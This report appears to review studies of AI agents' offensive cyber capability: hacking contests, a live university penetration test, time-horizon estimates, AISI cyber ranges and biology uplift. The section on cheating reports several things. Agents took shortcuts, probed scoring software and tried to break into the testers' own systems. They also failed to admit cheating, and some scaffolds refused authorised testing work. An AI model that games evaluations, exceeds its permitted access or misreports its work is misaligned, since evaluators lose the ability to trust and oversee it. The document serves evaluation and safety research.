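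### Teams that chose to use AI

NeuroGrid didn't assign teams to its two contests at random. People who entered the contest for AI agents had probably built or configured one, which takes technical skill and commitment, while anyone could register for the human-only contest. This difference would exaggerate the benefit of AI. But some of the best hackers may have preferred to compete without AI, which would hide some of the benefit. It's unclear from the results which effect was larger.

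In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams, which allowed both people and AI agents, higher-ranked teams were more likely to register agents. Of the 100 highest-ranked teams, 17 of the top 25 registered at least one agent account, compared with 16 of the other 75, calculated from counts in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Across the whole competition, 54 teams did so. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of all flags, although people may also have used AI and submitted the answers themselves. Hack The Box accepts that the pattern doesn't prove that agents made teams stronger. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner.

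This pattern also seems to conflict with the idea that AI mainly helps weak teams. In NeuroGrid the ratio was smallest among the top teams, while in the 2026 event AI use was most common among the top teams. These findings can both be true, because the NeuroGrid ratio describes how teams with AI performed and the 2026 finding describes which teams chose to use it. Neither is an estimate of how much AI would help a given team.

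The CSAW contest has the same problem on a smaller scale. Teams had ten days to work on 16 challenges and chose how to use AI.

| Chosen way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a chatbot or coding assistant | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Agent with human help | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order fits the idea that an agent beats a person with a chatbot and that a person who helps an agent beats both. But only five teams used an agent, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have differed in experience and effort. The table also leaves out 16 teams that took part but produced no valid solution, so the averages are too high, possibly by different amounts for each way of working. Solving challenges counted for only 30 per cent of a team's score, against 50 per cent for creativity, and autonomous entries could earn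 a bonus, so a team trying to win had reason to build something original even if a simpler method would have solved more.

The CSAW results do support the finding that people tend to delegate. Xi and colleagues used a language model to classify 48 conversations between competitors and AI, and it labeled 29 as led by the AI. Those 29 averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten when people and AI reasoned together. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12.

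Organisers could address self-selection by giving each team AI for a randomly chosen half of the challenges and running an agent on all of them. This would test people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same challenges. Teams could still cheat, and they might object to losing their tools for half the challenges. Hack The Box has argued that competitions should record where AI helped, how many wrong flags a team submitted and how much computing it paid for. Those records would be useful, but they wouldn't make the teams comparable.

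Hack The Box has a financial interest in the results. It sells security training, and in its NeuroGrid report, under the title "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", it advises corporate security heads to train staff in both security and the use of agents. Less than two weeks after the competition, the company launched a product for testing AI agents alongside people, SiliconANGLE reported in *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). A finding that AI makes a big difference but still needs skilled people would help sell both the training and the testing product. The counts of teams and solves are probably sound, since competitors could see the scoreboard. The choice of 3.2 as the headline figure and the conversion of leaderboard positions into career stages deserve more suspicion.

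## Professional penetration testers and AI agents on a working university network

The organisers of a hacking competition know how many flaws there are and that each can be exploited, but real attackers know neither. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) moved the comparison to a working university network. They paid ten security professionals to look for weaknesses and gave several AI agents the same job. One agent, running on the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of the ten professionals.

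A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems. Testers look for weaknesses, show what an attacker could do with them, and report them so the organisation can fix them. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as open-ended exploration, in which testers interpret partial evidence and decide which leads to pursue.

### The network, the people and the agents

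The network belonged to Stanford's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, five of which were accessible only through a private connection. The university scanned it for known flaws every month and required prompt repairs. The researchers neither added nor removed any machines.

The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals, professional organisations and online security communities, and selected them by questionnaire. All ten held security certificates, and seven had found flaws in software with thousands of users or more. Each received a flat $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual computer with standard hacking tools. The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours of work and gave them access for four days.

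ARTEMIS divides the work among several copies of a model. A supervisor keeps a task list and starts sub-agents to investigate leads, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran each of two configurations once. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated the supervisor role among five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

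The researchers also tried five existing scaffolds. Claude Code and one research scaffold refused the task, and another stalled early, so all three found nothing. The two refusals are weak evidence about capability, because the same models did the work when run in ARTEMIS. Of the other two, OpenAI's Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent, a research scaffold, stopped in under two hours (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*).

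Because people depended on the network, a researcher watched every agent continuously and could shut it down, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The rules banned destructive actions and anything likely to cause an outage, and no agent left the permitted area. The observers were there to stop an agent if necessary, not to guide it, so the results still count as those of AI working alone.

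### Scoring without an answer key

No hidden string proves success on a real network, so people had to check every report. Each valid finding then earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and for technical difficulty. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, both on a scale of 1 to 10, the difficulty points were:

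- *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw;
- *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it existed.

A critical flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8 therefore earned 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult work, although they note that penetration testers normally favour flaws that are easy to exploit. Attackers have good reason to do the same, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attacker.

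The total also depends on how graders divide findings. One professional received separate credit for outdated software on three generations of the same equipment, while ARTEMIS reported several poorly protected management systems as a single finding. Splitting that finding into two with the same ratings would have added 10 to 14 points to ARTEMIS's score.

Nobody knows how many flaws the network contained. The professionals submitted 69 valid reports covering 49 different flaws. Judging by the published list and overlap chart, only one professional found each of about 40 of those flaws. The chance that the next valid report would describe a new flaw is commonly estimated as the share of existing reports that describe a flaw nobody else reported. Here that is about 40 of 69, or about 58 per cent. The ten professionals had therefore probably left many flaws undiscovered, so the study's results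 can be used to rank testers but not to work out what share of the network's flaws any of them found.

Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security firm Ethiack, propose a way to score agents when the list of known flaws is incomplete. A language model compares each report with the list, and an algorithm credits each known flaw at most once. Experts periodically review the reports that match nothing, add any real flaws to the list and rescore every agent. For example, if an agent submits ten reports and six match a list of 20 known flaws, it appears to have a 40 per cent error rate. If experts then find that three of the other four reports are also correct, the error rate falls to 10 per cent, and the agent has found 9 of 23 known flaws instead of 6 of 20.

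### The ranking and how much it can bear

The table shows selected results from the 15 people and agents that submitted findings.

| | Rank | Score | Reports | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 4 |
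| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the ten professionals | – | 61.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration comes second overall, and this ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It also comes second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. The published scores seem to contain an error. Applying the severity points to the published findings gives the fourth-placed participant 72 points for severity instead of 64, which would lift this participant to third, 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

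Chance is a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to give statistical tests enough power. If both ARTEMIS configurations were only as good as the professionals, at least one would finish in the top two of the 12 about 32 per cent of the time. Each configuration also ran only once, and Conde and colleagues warn that a single run rarely represents an agent's expected performance, because small early differences can change its later actions. The results are good evidence that an agent could compete with professionals on this task, but they don't establish that it was better than most of them.

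The winner had explored the network from outside before receiving the official computer, which further complicates the ranking. Lin and colleagues also used one participant's work to design a second version of their scaffold, but they don't say whether they scored that version. If they did, the AI-alone result includes some expertise from a professional who had already worked on the same target.

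The choice of scaffold made a clear difference on the university network but not on the Cybench challenges. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. A scaffold that keeps track of many leads for hours adds little on a short, self-contained challenge, so testers who rely on such challenges may underestimate what an agent can do elsewhere.

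### False reports and the cost of checking them

Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was false and one was a duplicate. The better ARTEMIS configuration submitted two false reports out of 11 (18 per cent, with an interval from about 5 to 48 per cent). The GPT-5 configuration submitted four false reports and one duplicate out of 11. These errors got past a module designed to catch them. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page, a mistake a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

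Lin and colleagues compare an ARTEMIS configuration that cost $18 an hour and came seventh with a professional at $60 an hour. The ARTEMIS configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

The $60 an hour corresponds to an average American penetration tester's salary of about $125,000 a year. Clients pay considerably more, usually $2,000 to $2,500 a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025).

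The next table uses the salary figure and the agents' average hourly model fees. The last row adds the cost of checking each report, whether a person or an agent submitted it. The checking cost of one hour at $60 per report is invented but plausible.

| | Professionals | ARTEMIS, several models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten hours | $600 | $590 | $182 |
| Cost per valid finding | $87 | $66 | $30 |
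| Cost per valid finding, with checking | $149 | $139 | $140 |

On these assumptions, checking removes nearly all of the cheaper agent's advantage. The table also leaves out the cost of building ARTEMIS and paying the staff who watched it. One observer at $60 an hour would raise the cheaper configuration's running cost from $18 to $78 an hour. But the agents would again look much cheaper if the comparison used the professionals' market rates.

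An attacker who doesn't care about outages needs no safety observer and can often find out that a lead is false by trying to use it. The attempt takes time and may alert the defenders, but it doesn't require a formal review. Cost comparisons based on legitimate penetration testing may therefore understate how cheap agents are for criminals.

### Where people and agents did better

ARTEMIS was good at working through a large network systematically. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once and could follow up one lead while looking for others. A professional whose work the researchers examined closely noted a promising server but never went back to it. ARTEMIS also worked well through text commands. The professionals' browsers would not load an old server's web page, so none of them got into that server, but both ARTEMIS configurations did.

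The professionals were better than ARTEMIS at using graphical interfaces. Lin and colleagues report that 80 per cent of them found a serious flaw that required using one, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same system and moved on. The best professionals were also more likely to build on a finding to see how much further they could get.

To test whether ARTEMIS had missed some flaws because it lacked technical skill, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four of them, at five levels of detail. It found the intended flaw in 7 of 12 runs with substantive hints, and in 1 of 8 with only basic information or the name of the machine. It found each of the four flaws at least once. They conclude that the agent's main difficulty was recognising what to look for, not carrying out the technical work.

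The tests with hints are the study's only evidence about what an operator might add. A knowledgeable person could probably have improved the agent's results by pointing it in the right direction. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, which an attacker on an unfamiliar network would not, so the tests show what perfect direction might achieve rather than what a typical operator would contribute. There was also only one run for each flaw and level of hint.

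### Less time and weaker defences than usual

Penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, but these professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The short limit may have favoured ARTEMIS, which searched broadly and quickly. With more time, the professionals could have returned to neglected leads and pushed further into the network. More time could also have helped ARTEMIS, so it isn't clear how the ranking would have changed.

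The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show what people and agents could find when nobody stopped them. An agent that probes several targets at once might attract attention sooner than a careful person, but this study can't show whether it would. Testing on a real network adds irrelevant activity, old equipment and unexpected faults, but not necessarily realistic defence.

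### No professionals working with AI

The study has human-only and AI-alone conditions but no AI-assisted one. Lin and colleagues also don't say whether the professionals in the human-only condition could use AI tools. In the published instructions, they told the professionals to work as they normally would, which by September 2025 may have included asking a chatbot for help. If some did, the study compares an agent with a mix of AI-assisted and unassisted people.

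The study had no group of professionals working with AI, so it can't measure uplift. A professional directing ARTEMIS might have beaten everyone, or might have wasted time on its false reports. The study also can't measure how much a human operator would add to the agent, so the agent's high rank is no evidence that human attackers have become unnecessary or would only hinder it.

The study also can't show what a novice could do. The AI-alone result suggests that someone able to run ARTEMIS, which the researchers have published, could obtain a useful list of weaknesses. That person would still have to work out which findings were real and turn those into an attack. No participant had to steal data, stay hidden or cause damage, so even the professionals' results don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed.

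An attacker who finds more flaws isn't always more likely to get in. All ten professionals, both ARTEMIS configurations and Codex found at least one critical flaw. If an attacker needs only one such flaw, all the professionals had already succeeded, and an agent couldn't raise their success rate. It could still make attacks cheaper, or let one person attack more organisations.

The student competition in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had an AI-assisted group, but its tasks were exercises. Adding such a group to a live test would be expensive because the professionals' scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points. Researchers would need about 32 professionals with AI and 32 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point uplift. At $2,000 each, their fees would total $128,000.

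As of October 2026, no repeat of the ARTEMIS study with newer models or an AI-assisted group was known. The conference version (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers as the original. The models tested are now more than a year old, and RAND's repeat of a different study showed how quickly results can change with newer models and better agent software. The finding that agents struggle with graphical interfaces may be among the first to go out of date, because Lin and colleagues expected progress in computer use to remove much of the difficulty.

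## Using human working time as a scale for AI agents

Repeating the Stanford comparison for every new model would mean hiring professionals each time. Researchers can avoid this by timing experts once on each task, as a measure of its difficulty, and then running any number of agents on the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and others have since applied it to hacking.

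A horizon is based on how long a task takes a human, not how long it takes the agent. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that UK AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. In a horizon calculation, this counts as a 12-hour task.

### From expert times to a horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. Researchers time experts on each task, or estimate how long an expert would need.
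2. They run the agent on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the expert time. Using the logarithm means that going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 to 20 hours.
4. They read off the expert time at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve is a logistic function:

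*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

*P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the expert time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) halve each time the expert time doubles.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 20 at each of five lengths. The invented results below fit a curve with *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 1.

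| Expert time | Tasks solved | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 of 20 | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 20 | 5% | 6% |

This agent has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Another agent with the same one-hour horizon but a steeper curve (*b* = 2) would be more dependable on short tasks, with an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes, but would solve only about 6 per cent of the four-hour tasks instead of 20 per cent.

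Using a horizon to predict success on a long attack is risky. If an agent has a three-hour horizon and an attack would take an expert 21 hours, the agent's predicted chance of success is 12.5 per cent on the curve with *b* = 1. But if the attack consists of seven separate three-hour tasks and the agent has an even chance at each, it will complete all seven less than 1 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to run agents on long attacks directly.

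Researchers measure progress by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting an exponential curve, which gives the horizon's doubling time.

### Estimates for hacking

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks, with estimated expert times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. Each model attempted each task only once. Peters announced a larger study later that year in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

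Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, published that study in 2026. It used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Those rates equal about 2.3-fold and 4.3-fold growth a year.

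AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 on the institute's own set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. AISI made that estimate in February 2026, three months after estimating 8 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
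| Success rate used | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Recent doubling time | about 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |

The horizons differ far more than the doubling times. Part of the difference comes from the success rate used. If *b* is 1, an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour. But Peters and Lyptus both used 50 per cent. Even if a full year separated their models, doubling every five months would have raised the horizon from six minutes to about half an hour, not three hours. Much of the increase must therefore come from changes in the tasks, the expert times and how the models were run.

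### Errors in the expert times

If every expert time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, but the doubling time doesn't change. This may be why the studies agree more on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are.

Times from hacking competitions are one source of such errors. Organisers record when the first entrant solves each challenge, and Peters used these records as the main guide for estimating how long other tasks take. But the first entrant to finish is faster than a typical expert and is often a team. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could help explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

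Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they distort the trend. Doubling every 5.7 months for two years gives about 4.2 doublings. If researchers had overestimated expert times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be due to the error, and the true doubling time would be about 7.5 months.

The long tasks also have the weakest data. AISI's set has 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter, describes Lyptus's times as estimates that the ten professionals "calibrated", which suggests that not every task has a measured time. Timing every task just once would have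 required each professional to complete about 29 tasks.

The choice of experts also affects the measured times. According to its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered professionals tasks matched to their skills. A specialist might need an hour for a task that takes a general penetration tester a day. But even a specialist has to spend time getting to know an unfamiliar target, so a task that takes three hours in a study may take much less time for an insider who already knows the system.

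Researchers must also decide how to count experts who give up. If three experts finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth stops after 10 hours, the median time among those who finished is 4 hours. Counting the fourth as slower than the others raises the median to 6 hours. Leaving out the people who gave up makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so agents that solve them look less capable.

### How much the agent may spend

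Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number an agent may use on each task. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a cap of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a cap of ten million. Raising the cap fivefold therefore lengthened the horizon by about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate.

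A time horizon therefore describes a model run with a particular scaffold and token budget. UK AISI warns that tests with too small a budget underestimate the horizon. They can also underestimate the rate of progress, because recent models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose a larger budget raises an old model's horizon from 20 to 30 minutes and a new model's from 3 to 10 hours. The new model's horizon is 9 times the old one's with the small budget and 20 times with the large one.

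AISI nevertheless limits its agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

### When agents solve the longest tasks

By May 2026, the newest models could solve nearly all of AISI's tasks even with the limit. Researchers call such a set of tasks saturated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

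Saturation makes a horizon almost impossible to estimate. If an agent solves six out of six 10-hour tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be 99 per cent or as low as about 61 per cent. With *b* = 1, a rate of 99 per cent implies a horizon of 990 hours, and 61 per cent implies about 15 hours. Running the same six tasks again would not narrow this range much.

Both models were well above AISI's earlier trend, and the institute says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Finding out requires harder tasks and more expert time. Measuring three completion times for each of 20 new 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of expert work, and the next model might still solve most of the tasks.

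### Cyber ranges with nobody defending them

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps that depend on one another. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to gain full control. In April 2026 the institute estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An earlier UK AISI paper estimated 14 hours, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

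The number of completed steps is an uneven measure of progress. In the earlier paper's tests, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. But UK AISI estimated that those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work, or 43 per cent, as the remaining ten steps were much harder on average.

With ten million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a newer version of the same model then completed it in 6 of 10, though a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a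 range based on an industrial control system, which is better evidence of improvement. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI didn't calculate horizons from its ranges because it had only two when it published these estimates. The ranges also had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's challenges, which an agent also solved, had no defenders either. Infosecurity Magazine quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network.

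### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no attack route. The agent started without login details and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

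AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) with the numbers of runs from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
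| Median running time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. All these models ran with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. At the same price per token, the 2.5 million tokens allowed in AISI's horizon tests would cost less than $6.

The published accounts give no expert completion time for Zero Energy, so it can't be placed on the human-time scale. The closest thing to a human result is second-hand. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. But reviewing a design is very different from spending days attacking the finished network, so the review doesn't show whether a team of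 professionals with the same access and a week to work would have succeeded.

The network was better protected than AISI's earlier ranges. Its corporate, management and research parts were administered separately, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and the computers signed or encrypted internal traffic and ran automated protection software. However, AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services or real users.

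A router error also helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal services from the start. The designers had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. Because the agents skipped part of the intended attack, their results don't set a minimum for the network as AISI designed it. Engadget reports that AISI nevertheless considers the results to show only the models' minimum capabilities, and more money or better software could improve the results.

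Nobody was watching the network for intruders, which matters more the longer an attack takes. Suppose a security team has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the agent in each hour. An attack of 5 hours 18 minutes, the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra, would finish without being stopped about 57 per cent of the time. That falls to 20 per cent at the model's median of 15.4 hours, and to about 1 per cent at GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. Two models that both solve every run could pose very different threats to a defended network.

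Those detection rates are invented, and an agent that knew it faced defenders might work differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The undefended test may be fairly realistic for a company that rarely checks its alarms.

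### Agents that cheat

Horizon estimates can also be wrong when an agent gets the answer without solving the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and probing the test software for the answer.

Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat in some runs, at rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the language model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. In one test, where a setup mistake had made the task impossible, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

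These are only attempts to cheat. AISI reviews the records of its runs by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. The review is slow, but asking the agents whether they cheated can't replace it, because they often failed to admit it. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers who find cheating can count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and the choice can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks. It solves four properly, gets the answer by cheating in four and fails in 12. The last column shows the 50 per cent horizon implied by these attempts alone, with *b* = 1.

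| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 hour |
| Left out | 4 of 16 (25%) | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Counts as success | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut hadn't existed. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. If that isn't possible, testers should publish the results under all three treatments.

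How an agent cheats also matters for security. Stealing the answer from the scoring software doesn't make an agent more dangerous, because a real target has no such software. But an agent that breaks into a machine the testers had placed off limits has done something a criminal might find useful.

### Why a horizon doesn't measure what a novice can do

A horizon study uses experts' times only to rank the tasks by difficulty. The agent's success rate is an AI-alone result because nobody works with the agent. No novice attempts the tasks either, so the study doesn't measure uplift or the operator contribution.

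Expert time is also a poor guide to how hard a task is for a novice. Two tasks might each take an expert three hours, but one is a tedious search that a patient novice could finish in a day, while the other depends on specialised knowledge and would leave a novice still stuck after a month. An agent with a three-hour horizon might solve each task half the time. It would mostly save the novice time on the search, but on the specialised task it could raise the novice's chance of success from zero to 50 per cent, provided that the novice could run the agent as well as the researchers did.

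The range results have the same gap. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results. That person might have to be an expert. A novice could pay for more tokens, which AISI found improved performance without requiring technical skill from the operator. But AISI had given the agents access to the network and turned off their safeguards, and a novice would have to gain access and get past the safeguards alone.

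## Novices, experts and AI models on computer-based biology problems

The main concern in biology is that AI could give a malicious novice an expert's ability, but AISI's tests included no novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used biology problems that people can solve at a computer to compare four groups in a single study: novices with the internet, novices with the internet and AI, experts with the internet (as a reference point), and AI models alone.

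### Two groups of novices

The 57 novices were in two groups. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English, film or psychology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions from six task sets, and the researchers had each person alternate between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task.

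| Task set | Type of problem | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting, select all correct statements | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems, select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques, select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, one correct option | 28 | 1.5 hours |
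| World Class Biology | Research questions, short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Design problem in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Results on the first six sets come from only ten people. Alternating the conditions avoids the main flaw in Meta's employee study, where everyone used the AI second. Carryover between conditions could still make the AI look less useful than it was.

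Participants with AI could use several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. The control group used ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. The participants were novices only in biology, and some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

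Zhang and colleagues found that novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or about 3.4 times the accuracy. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which is strong evidence that AI helped, because even the low end is far above 1.

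At a success rate of 5 per cent, the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18 per cent, close to the published figure. The same odds ratio means very different things at other starting points:

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Ratio of accuracies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
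| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 | 14 points |

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of success rates only when success is rare. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5 per cent of students with AI and 32.4 per cent of those without it made the correct diagnosis. The odds ratio was 7.0, but the success rate with AI was only 2.4 times as high. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends publishing both a ratio and a difference.

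Which task set shows the larger uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI multiplied novices' accuracy by 5.4, from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, AI multiplied their accuracy by only 4.0, from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, but the gain was larger, at 31 percentage points.

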